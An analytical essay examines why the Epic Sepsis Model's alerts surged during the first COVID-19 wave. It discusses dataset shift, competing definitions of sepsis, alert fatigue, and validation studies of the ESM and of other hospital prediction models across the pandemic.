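The technology group covers new measuring devices, new ways of coding data and new software. One example is a more sensitive blood test for troponin, a protein that heart muscle releases when it is damaged, which changed what a detectable level meant. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model of deaths in intensive care whose accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital replaced its data management software. Technology is an unlikely cause of the surge in sepsis alerts, because the rise appeared when Wong and colleagues aligned hospitals in four health systems by the date of their first COVID-19 case. A software change would have had to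 follow the same schedule to cause it.

The checklist's changes in population and setting include new demographics, a new type of clinic, new treatments, changes in how common a disease is, seasons, and new diseases or other unexpected events. COVID-19 fits at least three of these. The checklist illustrates unexpected events with Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated influenza from web searches and missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

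Behavior covers payment incentives, patients' habits, clinical practice, definitions of disease, and the effects of the AI system on its users. Of these, clinical practice matters most for the ESM because many of the model's inputs record what staff do. A new order set (a standard bundle of tests and drugs ordered together), or a change in when staff use one, can alter a model's output considerably. The supplement cites a study in which the timing of a laboratory order was more informative than the result for up to 86% of tests. It also says that such orders can inflate risk scores if staff place them routinely.

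In the invented model, ordering antibiotics for a feverish, fast-breathing patient raises the patient's score from 4.7 to 11.9. If a doctor does this for every such patient until the coronavirus test comes back, they all trigger alerts, even though their physical condition hasn't changed. Doctors in Michigan did prescribe this way. More than half of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 that spring received antibiotics within two days, and the practice became less common between March and April, when test results began to arrive faster. Early prescribing therefore probably added to the ESM's alerts too, although no one has measured by how much.

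Kamran and colleagues provide some evidence that the ESM is especially sensitive to orders. They compared it with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders from the current stay. The two models ranked patients about equally well when the researchers included all scores. Excluding scores from after the first sign of treatment lowered the AUROC by 0.15 for the ESM and by 0.09 for the simple model.

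A change in what clinicians order does not fit neatly into any of the three statistical kinds. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) proposes the name clinical presence shift for changes in when staff record information and what they record. The recorded inputs and the risk associated with them can both change even when the patients and their diseases do not. Routine antibiotics have both effects, because more patients have an order on file and the order is weaker evidence that a doctor suspects sepsis.

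How often staff record measurements can also change. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) found that the share of emergency patients with recorded vital signs rose at Southampton General Hospital in England at the start of the pandemic. A model that treats a missing breathing rate as normal would score some of those patients higher only because a nurse had recorded the rate.

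### Telling sicker patients from a changed meaning of fever

A hospital can detect a change in a model's inputs without knowing who developed sepsis. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency visits at a hospital in Western Australia in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*. They compared each input's distribution with its distribution in the training years, then trained a second model to predict which period a visit came from. That model reached an AUROC of 0.70, compared with the 0.5 expected if the two periods had been alike, so the inputs had clearly changed. For the ESM, the same method could show whether fever, breathing rate or antibiotic orders had changed most, and how much of the change was due to patients with COVID-19.

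Testing for label shift requires outcomes as well. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024) examines models that predict deaths after surgery at a German university hospital. About 1% of patients died in April and May 2020, the same as before, so the researchers could largely disregard label shift. The inputs, including age, blood tests and the number of specialist consultations before surgery, had changed significantly.

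Concept shift is harder to establish, because it requires comparing outcomes for patients with the same inputs before and during the surge. Kagerbauer and colleagues had only indirect evidence of it, in that the models that did best during the pandemic relied on different inputs from the best earlier models. They considered covariate shift the most likely cause of the models' decline, with some concept shift as well. Duckworth and colleagues had inputs and outcomes for 4,726 emergency visits during the pandemic and still found it difficult to tell whether covariate shift or concept shift had lowered their model's accuracy.

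A covariate shift can look like a concept shift when a model is too simple. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that such a model may fit well only for some combinations of inputs. For example, a basic logistic regression adds the same amount to the risk score for fast breathing whether or not the patient has chronic lung disease. If that amount was always wrong for one group, and the surge brought in many more patients from that group, the model would make many more errors even though the true risk for each patient had not changed.

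For the ESM, the most informative comparison would be between patients with similar scores, say between 6 and 10, before and during the surge. Reviewers would count how many developed bacterial sepsis, separately for patients with and without COVID-19. If the rate was the same in every group, sicker patients would be a sufficient explanation. A lower rate only among the COVID-19 patients would support the claim about fever, and matching patients on their main inputs as well as their scores would help rule out the kind of error described above. A lower rate in both groups would suggest a broader cause, such as a change in prescribing. Reviewers would need to apply one definition of sepsis throughout, because doctors might have identified or treated it differently that spring.

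A measure of ranking, such as the AUROC, would not be enough to identify the kind of shift. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ESM's discrimination was similar for patients with and without COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. But if COVID-19 cut every patient's odds of bacterial sepsis to a quarter, the patients at highest risk would still rank highest, and the AUROC within the group would be the same. Only the observed rate of sepsis at a given score would reveal the change. Kamran and colleagues had most of the data needed to compare these rates, with scores and sepsis outcomes from both before and during the surge, but they reported the model's accuracy for the whole period combined.

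## When a sepsis alert on a COVID-19 patient is false

Finlayson and colleagues called Michigan's extra alerts "spurious," which could mean that the patients did not have sepsis, that they had it but their nurses already knew, or that the usual sepsis treatment would not have helped them. An alert can be false in one of these senses and not the others, so the number of false alerts depends on which meaning a reviewer chooses.

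### Whether COVID-19 can count as sepsis

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection." This is the current definition, and *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* for 2024 use the same wording. The definition covers every kind of infection, including viral ones.

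Organ dysfunction means a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which gives 0 to 4 points each for the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The lung points depend on the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air the patient breathes in. A ratio of 400 or more scores zero, and a ratio below 300 scores at least two. A COVID-19 patient can therefore have sepsis from lung failure alone, with normal blood pressure and healthy kidneys.

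Fever and fast breathing are no longer enough to diagnose sepsis in a patient with an infection. They were enough under the 1991 definition, which required an infection and two of the four signs in the systemic inflammatory response criteria. The 2016 task force unanimously judged that rule unhelpful because these signs may be a normal and useful response to infection. A COVID-19 patient with a temperature of 38.5°C and 24 breaths a minute meets the 1991 definition, but those signs alone don't meet the 2016 definition.

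Researchers studying thousands of records can't examine each patient, so they need a rule that a computer can apply. In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) assumed that staff suspected an infection if they had taken a culture of blood, urine or another body fluid and given antibiotics. The culture had to follow the antibiotic within 24 hours, or the antibiotic had to follow the culture within 72 hours. They dated the infection from whichever came first and looked for organ dysfunction from 48 hours before that time to 24 hours after it. The culture did not have to be positive, which is reasonable, since Singer and colleagues report positive cultures in only 30% to 40% of sepsis cases.

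Whether a COVID-19 patient meets this rule depends heavily on what the doctor does. Suppose two patients have the same degree of lung failure from the virus. One doctor takes a blood culture and starts antibiotics while waiting for the coronavirus test, and the other recognizes a typical case of COVID-19 and does neither. Under the rule, only the first patient counts as having sepsis.

Vaughn, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Empiric Antibacterial Therapy and Community-Onset Bacterial Co-infection in Patients Hospitalized with COVID-19*, reviewed 1,705 patients at 38 Michigan hospitals. The share who received antibiotics in their first two days ranged from 27% to 84% across hospitals. The overall share fell from 66.7% in March to 46.7% in April. An evaluation of the ESM that used the 2016 computer rule would probably have found less sepsis among COVID-19 patients in April than in March,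 even if they were equally ill, because fewer received antibiotics.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) surveillance definition of sepsis, which is closer to the one Michigan used in its pre-pandemic validation, usually requires at least four days of antibiotics. COVID-19 patients who received early antibiotics took them for a median of three days in the hospital. At least half of these patients would therefore not have met the definition, unless an exception applied, such as death before the fourth day.

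The alerts can also affect whether a patient is counted as having sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* notes that the alert was active throughout the study and may have encouraged staff to order antibiotics and cultures. If an alert leads a doctor to order both for a COVID-19 patient with failing lungs, the patient meets the computer's definition of sepsis and the alert looks correct.

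### Viral sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals

Shappell and colleagues avoided this dependence on prescribing by using a coronavirus test as the evidence of infection. They examined 431,017 admissions at five Mass General Brigham hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. They counted an admission as a COVID-19 hospitalization if the patient tested positive during the stay or in the three days before it, or had a COVID-19 flag in their record.

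To count as viral sepsis, the patient also had to have at least one sign of organ dysfunction within 14 days. The signs were

- oxygen support beyond a simple nasal tube, from a face mask up to a ventilator
- drugs to raise blood pressure
- blood lactate of at least 2.0 mmol/L
- a specified worsening of creatinine, bilirubin or platelets.

Patients who met the criteria because of a problem other than breathing also had to need supplemental oxygen, because COVID-19 is mainly a lung disease. To check the criteria, physicians on the team read 200 randomly chosen COVID-19 records and applied the 2016 definition of sepsis. The criteria had correctly classified 90.6% of the patients with viral sepsis and 91.2% of those without it.

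Viral sepsis was present in 28.2% of COVID-19 hospitalizations (6,558 of 23,276). In March to May 2020, 33.4% of patients with viral sepsis died in the hospital. By September to November 2022, that share had fallen to 14.9%, close to the 14.5% for presumed bacterial sepsis over the whole study.

In spring 2020, the period most relevant to the alerts, the five hospitals had 1,469 admissions with viral sepsis, of which 490 ended in death, and 2,204 with presumed bacterial sepsis, of which 307 did. The virus thus accounted for 40% of sepsis cases and 61% of sepsis deaths. Dismissing alerts on patients with viral sepsis as false leaves out the sepsis patients who were most likely to die.

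Shappell and colleagues found similar mortality trends with a stricter version of the criteria that required high-flow oxygen or a ventilator, and a group in which one in three died was plainly very ill. Both findings address the concern that an oxygen mask is weak evidence of organ failure, which matters because 82% of the viral cases involved the lungs. A more serious weakness is that these hospitals tested nearly every patient. Some people who were there for another reason tested positive, and the criteria may have counted organ damage with a different cause as viral.

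The definition of sepsis can change a warning system's apparent accuracy severalfold. If a crude system alerted on every COVID-19 patient, 28% of its alerts would be correct by the Massachusetts criteria. The figure would be 16% by billing codes, which Epic used to define sepsis when it developed the ESM. That rate comes from the national sample analyzed in *Clinical Outcomes and Hospital Resource Utilization Among Patients with Sepsis and COVID-19*, in which 939,864 of 5,934,565 COVID-19 hospitalizations had a sepsis diagnosis. If only a confirmed bacterial infection on arrival counted, the figure would be 3.5%, the rate Vaughn and colleagues found in Michigan.

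These populations differ, and the 3.5% is surely too low. Only 7.7% of the Michigan patients had a respiratory culture in their first three days, compared with 32.3% of pneumonia patients in an earlier study at hospitals in the state, possibly because staff feared that collecting samples would spread the virus. The ESM would also do better than the crude system if it picked out sicker patients. But whether viral sepsis counts, or only bacterial sepsis, could easily affect the measured PPV (the share of alerts that are correct) more than any change in the model's performance.

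### Four invented patients

The following patients all have a score of 6 or more. The table uses the 2016 definition of sepsis, and "usual response" means cultures, antibiotics and fluids.

| Patient | Has sepsis? | Do staff already know? | Does the usual response suit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering from a hip fracture, with bacterial pneumonia and failing kidneys that nobody has noticed | Yes | No | Yes |
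| On a ventilator with COVID-19 | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| COVID-19 with fever and fast breathing, organs working normally | No | They know about the infection | No |
| COVID-19, ninth day in hospital, with a new bloodstream infection from a catheter | Yes | They know about the virus but not the bacteria | Yes |

Hospitals buy sepsis models for cases like the hip fracture patient. The alert is correct, the staff did not already know about the sepsis, and early antibiotics could save the patient's life.

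For a patient on a ventilator, the alert is correct but gives the staff no new information. The ESM had this weakness before COVID-19 too, because clinicians' own orders raise the score.

Clinicians may also act before a patient meets the formal definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis under the 2016 definition. The ESM is meant to predict sepsis six hours ahead, so even a perfectly timed alert would come about an hour after the average clinician in the survey had decided to treat. However, clinicians probably decide faster on paper than on a busy ward, where signs appear one at a time and other patients also need attention.

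The usual response is also poorly suited to the ventilated patient. Vaughn and colleagues note that antibiotics have no known benefit in COVID-19 without a bacterial infection. Extra fluid can worsen breathing when the lungs are already failing. Wong and colleagues similarly note that many hospital procedures are designed for bacterial sepsis, so they may not fit COVID-19 even if the alerts are accurate. The table has "mostly not" because a doctor can rarely exclude a bacterial infection at the bedside, and a culture may still be worthwhile.

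The patient with only a fever comes closest to an ordinary false alarm. In the three-input model from the previous section, this patient triggers an alert only after a doctor orders antibiotics, perhaps as a precaution. Among Michigan patients who had started antibiotics and received a positive coronavirus test result before discharge, doctors stopped the antibiotics within a day of the result for 54%. Canceling the order would bring the invented model's score back below the threshold, although the patient's condition had not changed.

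Suppose, however, that this patient's lungs begin to fail two days later. The alert was false if only the next six hours count. The Michigan validation reported its main results over the whole hospitalization, and by that standard the alert was correct and very early.

Patients with catheter infections are less common but in the greatest danger. *Bacterial and fungal coinfections in COVID-19 patients hospitalized during the New York City surge* (Nori, Cowman and colleagues, 2020) identified such coinfections in 152 of 4,267 COVID-19 patients, or 3.6%. The time to a positive culture was six to seven days, and 57% of the infected patients died. Late infections were more frequent among the sickest patients. In the Massachusetts study, about 6% of patients with viral sepsis had a positive sputum culture in their first two days, but 19% had one at some point in their stay. Some of those cultures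 may have picked up bacteria living harmlessly in the airway.

If this patient's score has been above 6 since admission, and the hospital sends one alert a day, the alert for the catheter infection is the ninth. The nurse has answered eight that led to nothing new. The infection may have pushed the score from 20 to 35, but an alert that shows only that the score is above the threshold looks the same at both values. Researchers who count patients and accept only bacterial sepsis would say the model was right about this one, while those who count alerts would say it was right once in nine.

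### Alert fatigue and limited staff

*Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* (Gupta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2024) describes how alert fatigue from false alarms makes staff less responsive and delays treatment. The paper presents a rival model designed to produce fewer false alarms, so Gupta and colleagues had a reason to stress the problem, but the mechanism is easy to understand. A nurse who checks eight patients to find one with sepsis may keep checking. If the ratio becomes one in twenty, or if most of the correct alerts concern patients already on a ventilator, the nurse learns that an alert seldom requires action.

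The habit of dismissing alerts can harm patients whose alerts are accurate. The hip fracture patient's alert looks the same as the dozen COVID-19 alerts that the nurse dismissed earlier in the shift. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* therefore treats the effect of repeated alerts on workflow and trust as part of an alert system's usefulness, along with its PPV and false-positive rate.

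Even if staff trust every alert, they can still run out of time to respond. In the 24-hospital count, the average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to about 57. As an invented example, suppose a nurse needs 10 minutes to check a patient without sepsis and 40 minutes for a patient with it, because the nurse has to call a doctor, take cultures and start treatment. Suppose also that 12% of alerts are for patients with sepsis, which was the PPV in the pre-pandemic validation.

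| Invented scenario | Alerts per day | Correct alerts | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge, PPV 12% | 40 | 5 | 9 hours |
| Surge, PPV still 12% | 57 | 7 | 13 hours |
| Surge, PPV doubles to 24% | 57 | 14 | 16½ hours |

The most accurate of the three scenarios takes the most staff time. That time is well used if the extra correct alerts are for people like the hip fracture patient. If they are for patients on ventilators, staff spend much of it confirming what the intensive care team already knows, and in April 2020 it would have come from nurses with very sick patients to look after. Singh said in the University of Michigan press release on the alert count that even well-resourced hospitals have a limited capacity to respond to alerts from models. A hospital without enough staff time will answer some alerts late or not at all, including correct ones.

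### Whether "spurious" was the right word

The best argument for calling the alerts false is that a sepsis alert is meant to get a patient cultures and antibiotics sooner, so it has failed if the patient has a virus and no bacterial infection. Finlayson and colleagues seem to have had this in mind, since they write specifically about fevers and "bacterial sepsis." In Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Study Finds SARS-CoV-2-Associated Sepsis Was More Common, Deadly Than Previously Thought* (2023), Claire Shappell, who led the Massachusetts study, said that most people, including medical professionals, equate sepsis with bacterial infection, and that treatment guidelines and quality measures require immediate antibiotics for suspected cases.

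*Severe COVID-19 has a distinct phenotype from bacterial sepsis* adds some biological support. It compares intensive care patients who died of the two conditions and suggests that the body may respond differently to the virus and to bacteria. Because all of these patients died, the study is weak evidence about the ward patients whose alerts Michigan's nurses were answering.

Shappell herself takes the other side in the argument about definitions. In *Does Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Cause Sepsis?*, she, Klompas and Rhee contend that there should be no debate that the virus is an important cause of sepsis, and that using the term is beneficial. Two critical care specialists, Hallie Prescott of the University of Michigan and Timothy Girard of the University of Pittsburgh, take a similar view in the American Medical Association's *Sepsis survival has lessons for severe COVID-19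 care, recovery*. They observe that sepsis from the coronavirus, once it develops, is quite similar to sepsis from other causes.

An alert can also be useful without leading to antibiotics. Singer and colleagues recommend closer monitoring for sepsis in general, and possibly admission to intensive care. A nurse's visit could help a COVID-19 patient on an ordinary ward if the patient's oxygen is falling, even if the doctor then decides against antibiotics.

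The 2016 definition of sepsis, which was four years old when Michigan paused the alerts, plainly covers organ failure from a virus. This weakens the case for calling the alerts "spurious" if the word means that the patients did not have sepsis. The case is stronger if it means that the alerts were of little use, because staff knew which patients had COVID-19 and antibiotics would have helped few of them. But then the hospital's response to an alert was as much at fault as the model's prediction, and a more accurate sepsis model would not have fixed the problem.

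No published study has sorted Michigan's flagged patients into these groups. If the Massachusetts rate of 28% is a rough guide, and patients who scored 6 or more were sicker than the average COVID-19 patient, then a substantial minority of the alerts on COVID-19 patients, and possibly most, were for people who had sepsis or would soon develop it.

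## What happened to the accuracy of hospital prediction models

Nobody has published a review of Michigan's flagged patients, so the best evidence on whether the alerts became less accurate would come from comparing the ESM's performance just before and just after COVID-19 arrived. Wong and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals but did not check them against outcomes. The main ESM validations used data that ended before the pandemic, began around its start or later, or combined both periods. But researchers have tested several other hospital models on patients from before and during the pandemic. Most of these models still ranked patients well, but the share of correct alerts could change considerably.

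### Tests of the ESM itself

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, searched the literature up to August 2025 and found three ESM validations suitable for pooling, with a combined AUROC of 0.65. Two of the three studies come from Michigan. The pre-pandemic validation, with data ending in October 2019, gave an AUROC of 0.63. Kamran and colleagues found 0.62 using data from October 2018 to December 2020.

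The model could have performed very badly in April 2020 and these figures would still be similar. Kamran and colleagues had about 2,900 hospitalizations a month on average, so that month is unlikely to have made up more than 4% of their data. If the AUROC had dropped to 0.50 in April, no better than chance, the AUROC for the whole period would have been only about 0.005 lower.

The two studies differed more in how often the model alerted than in how well it ranked patients. In the pre-pandemic study, the model flagged 33% of hospitalizations with sepsis and 17% of the others. In the longer study, it flagged 38% of those with sepsis and about 22% of the others (calculated from the published PPV). Generally higher scores would raise both figures, and ten of the longer study's 27 months fell in the pandemic. But Kamran and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis, or had started treatment,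 before their first vital signs, which may account for some of the difference. PPV was 8% in the longer study, compared with 12% in the earlier one, mostly because sepsis was less common (4.9% of hospitalizations instead of 6.6%). With the earlier study's detection and false-alarm rates, the lower prevalence alone would reduce PPV to 9%.

In earlier work cited by Kamran and colleagues, the ESM ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. This is the result closest to the question, but it does not show how many of the alerts were correct.

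The third validation in the meta-analysis is a research letter on nine networked hospitals, *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023). It covers more than 800,000 encounters between January 1, 2020, and June 30, 2022, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The ESM performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple illnesses and more cancer patients.

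These findings do not isolate the effect of COVID-19. Only about the first ten weeks of the 30 months came before the surge, and the researchers compared hospitals rather than time periods. In the results that Patel and colleagues obtained for each hospital, even the link with sepsis rates depends heavily on two of the nine hospitals, which had sepsis in about 12% of encounters and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. The pattern is weak among the other seven. One hospital with 8.2% sepsis had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with 6.5% had only 0.60.

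The researchers' explanation could still apply to a surge. They suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other conditions in sicker patients. As an invented example, suppose a patient with sepsis has a higher score than a patient recovering from planned surgery 80% of the time, and a higher score than a seriously ill patient without sepsis 55% of the time. If the patients without sepsis are half surgical and half seriously ill, the AUROC is

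0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675

If canceled operations reduce the surgical share to 10%, it becomes

0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.575

Each kind of patient gets the same scores as before. The AUROC falls by 0.10 only because most of the patients who were easy to rank are no longer in the hospital. Something like this probably happened to the ESM in spring 2020, although the size of the effect is unknown.

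Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the ESM in two emergency departments in Houston. All 145,885 encounters date from 2023, and the health system had introduced the model only in December 2022, so the study can't show how the model performed at the start of the pandemic. PPV was 7.6% when sepsis had to occur within six hours of the alert, but 31.4% when it could occur at any point in the encounter, so a fair comparison of alerts before and during the surge would have to use the same time window for both.

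Wong and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 in 2026, but those are for version 2, a different model, so they don't show how accurate the original was during the first surge either.

### Another Epic model at Michigan

Michigan researchers compared the performance of another Epic model, the Epic Deterioration Index, in patients from before the pandemic and in patients with COVID-19. The index estimates the risk that a patient will soon die or need intensive care. Cummings, Ansari and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, tested it on 21,740 hospital stays from 2019 and on 607 stays of COVID-19 patients from 2020. When they treated each score as a separate prediction, the AUROC was 0.763 in the first group and 0.803 in the second. Patel and colleagues give 0.80 for both groups, apparently from an analysis that used one score per stay.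 The index therefore ranked COVID-19 patients by risk at least as well as it ranked earlier patients, although Epic had not designed it for the new disease.

Alerts from such a model could even have become more reliable. Cummings and colleagues recorded a death, a move to intensive care or another serious event in 4.0% of all eligible stays in 2019 and 24.3% of COVID-19 stays. If a threshold caught half of the patients who deteriorated and flagged a tenth of the others, the PPV would be 17% at the 2019 rate and 62% at the COVID-19 rate, even if the model itself had not improved.

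The ESM may not have performed as well. COVID-19 patients deteriorate mainly because their lungs fail, and fast breathing and low oxygen are good warnings of that regardless of the infection. The same signs are much weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. Cummings and colleagues also built a model, which scored 0.849 in COVID-19 patients, up from 0.819. They had left most treatments out of its inputs, partly because patterns of care can change with a new disease, but the ESM's inputs include medication orders.

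The Deterioration Index's accuracy varied by location. Patel and colleagues list a study of 500 COVID-19 patients outside Michigan in which the index's AUROC was 0.63.

### Deaths after surgery in Munich

The clearest decline in accuracy at the start of the pandemic comes from a university hospital in Munich. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict death after surgery from information available before the operation. They used training data ending in March 2020 and tested the models on 2,251 patients who had surgery in April and May. As in the United States, the hospital had postponed planned operations, and a larger share of its surgical patients were emergencies.

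The AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.914 for a model that used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, and from 0.942 to 0.914 for a neural network. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell much more, from 0.144 to 0.074 for XGBoost and from 0.187 to 0.074 for the neural network. This curve plots PPV (also called precision) against sensitivity (also called recall) as the threshold changes, so the area under it is a kind of average PPV. For a model that guesses at random, the AUPR equals the frequency of the outcome, which was about 1% here.

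PPV can fall by more than half while the AUROC barely changes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 surgical patients die. A model flags 200 patients, including 50 who die, for a PPV of 25%. In the next period, 300 of the survivors are much sicker than usual, and the model flags them too. It now flags 500 patients, including the same number who die, so the PPV falls to 10%.

The AUROC measures how often the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. With 100 deaths and 9,900 survivors, there are 990,000 such pairs, and the 300 sicker survivors are in 30,000 of them. Even if the model used to rank all of those 30,000 pairs correctly and now ranks them all wrongly, the AUROC falls by only 30,000/990,000, or about 0.03. A drop from 0.95 to 0.92, for example, would still leave it looking excellent. But when an outcome is rare, false alerts for a small fraction of the patients without it can outnumber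 the correct alerts.

Andonov and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale at a fixed threshold. The XGBoost model caught 72% of deaths before the pandemic and 77% during the first wave, a difference that chance could easily explain. The share of survivors it flagged rose from 7.3% to 10.6%, and PPV fell from 8.6% to 6.7%. These rates imply that the share of all patients flagged rose from about 7.8% to 11.2%. Among 2,251 people, that is about 77 more flagged patients than the old rates would have produced. Only about four of those 77 died, so the sudden change in patients added mostly false alarms in this case.

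However, only 22 patients died in the first wave, so these results are much less certain than they look. The published margin of error for the AUPR of 0.074 is 0.064 to 0.086, which is what a standard formula gives if the sample size is all 2,251 patients. But the margin of error depends mainly on the number of deaths, and with a sample size of 22 the same formula gives about 0.02 to 0.28, which includes the pre-pandemic value.

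Kagerbauer and colleagues examined the question again in 2024 with 269 models. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 in January to March 2020 to 0.87 in April and May, and the average AUPR fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Despite the large number of models, this adds limited confirmation because the first-wave patients were almost certainly the same people as before. They came from the same hospital, and the group again consisted of 2,251 patients with 22 deaths. The AUPR in early 2020 was also unusually high. It averaged only 0.12 on a larger group of patients from 2014 to 2019 whom the researchers had held back from training. Measured from that baseline, the AUPR fell by about 40% instead of about 70%.

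One of the 269 models was a penalized logistic regression, the same type as the ESM. Its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.90 and its AUPR from 0.19 to 0.08, and it did no worse than the more complex models. Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried giving recent patients more weight in training, using only the last six months of data, and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented the decline.

Andonov and colleagues' original XGBoost model recovered between June and September 2020, reaching an AUROC of 0.931 and an AUPR of 0.150. A version they had retrained with first-wave patients did worse in those months, with an AUPR of 0.052.

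Andonov and colleagues contrast their results with those of Duckworth and colleagues, whose model predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. At the start of the pandemic, that model's AUROC fell, but its AUPR rose because a much larger share of patients needed admission. The death rate in Munich stayed at about 1%, so the Munich models' AUPR did not get a similar boost. For the ESM, an increase in sepsis would have raised PPV, while an increase in feverish patients without sepsis would have lowered it, and both increases probably happened.

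### Sepsis models at two other German hospitals

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found no sign of a sudden decline in two sepsis models, one for a community hospital in Nürtingen and the other for a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen. Each model's AUROC stayed at or above 0.95 every year through 2021, with no significant differences between years. These values are high partly because the researchers evaluated each patient at the end of the stay, when the record contained nearly everything doctors had found.

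The share of patients the model flagged at Nürtingen rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 13.1% in 2019, 14.7% in 2020 and 17.2% in 2021, although its ability to rank patients by risk did not change. Sepsis was about as common in 2021 as in 2018, and the rate of missed cases was stable, so the share of patients correctly flagged stayed about the same. Because the total share flagged rose by 45%, PPV must have fallen by roughly 30%. The AUROC does not detect this kind of change because it depends only on the order of patients' scores, which stays the same if all their scores rise by the same amount.

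The increase in alerts at Nürtingen began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think the growing number of observations in patients' records probably caused it. Records also grew at Bad Oeynhausen, but the alert rate there barely changed. A rise in sepsis alerts during 2020 may therefore have a cause other than COVID-19, although the ESM's alerts rose within a few weeks, much too fast for a gradual process like the one at Nürtingen.

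The study reports figures for whole calendar years, which could hide a six-week drop in accuracy in spring 2020. Many of its researchers also worked for Dedalus, which sells hospital software, so they had an interest in finding that such models are stable.

### A blood-culture model that held up

A model trained without COVID-19 patients does not necessarily fail on them. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, followed one such model in Amsterdam. It predicts whether a blood culture taken in the emergency department will grow bacteria, to help doctors avoid unnecessary cultures. Between October 2021 and September 2022 it ran in the background on 3,035 visits, 328 of them by patients with COVID-19. Its average AUROC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 found in earlier tests.

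The monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, which is about as much variation as chance would produce. An average month had roughly 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so the AUC can easily be off by 0.1 in either direction. For the same reason, the study could have missed a moderate decline that lasted a month or two. The Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happened, also stayed within its expected range.

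This model had an easier task than the ESM in April 2020. By October 2021, doctors had treated COVID-19 for a year and a half, and nine in ten patients in the study did not have it. The model's inputs are age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results, so a change in prescribing would not directly alter its predictions. It also assessed only patients whose doctors had already decided to take a blood culture, and this group probably changed less than the hospital population as a whole. The Amsterdam results are good evidence that a model can remain accurate once a new disease has become a modest part of ordinary practice, but they don't show how accurate the same model would have been in the first month.

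### Slow drift in imitations of the ESM

Models can also lose accuracy gradually, over years, as hospitals change their patients, equipment and habits. The best-known evidence for this in connection with the ESM is the replica that Yang and colleagues, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and STAT, built for the news site's 2022 investigation. They used records from intensive care units at a Boston hospital, trained their models on patients from 2008 to 2010, and tested them on later patients. One imitation was a logistic regression, like the ESM. The other was a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's data hour by hour as a sequence. They also built a version of each without diagnosis codes, the standard codes hospitals use to record illnesses. The AUROCs were:

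| Imitation model | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Recurrent network, no diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, no diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

The recurrent network ended up only slightly better than chance, largely because the hospital switched to a new edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015. A model trained on the old codes could not recognize diabetes or heart failure under the new ones. Without the diagnosis codes, the network lost 0.045 over the whole period instead of 0.204.

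The hospital changed its codes in a single month, and the network's largest drop in accuracy is in the three-year group that includes the switch. The groups are too broad to show whether accuracy fell suddenly, but the switch is a more natural explanation for this part of the decline than slow drift.

The logistic regression lost about 0.08 with or without diagnosis codes, so the codes do not explain its decline. Yang and colleagues found a more gradual change that may have contributed. Over the years, staff took fewer samples for bacterial tests during a patient's first ten hours in intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after arrival. The researchers used the 2016 definition of sepsis, which depends partly on when staff take these samples, so the outcome the models had to predict had changed, perhaps without any change in the disease.

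They also imitated a sepsis model from another company, Dascena, that used only age and six vital signs. Its recurrent version lost just 0.016 and its logistic version 0.047. Blood pressure and temperature are recorded in much the same way from year to year, which probably helped.

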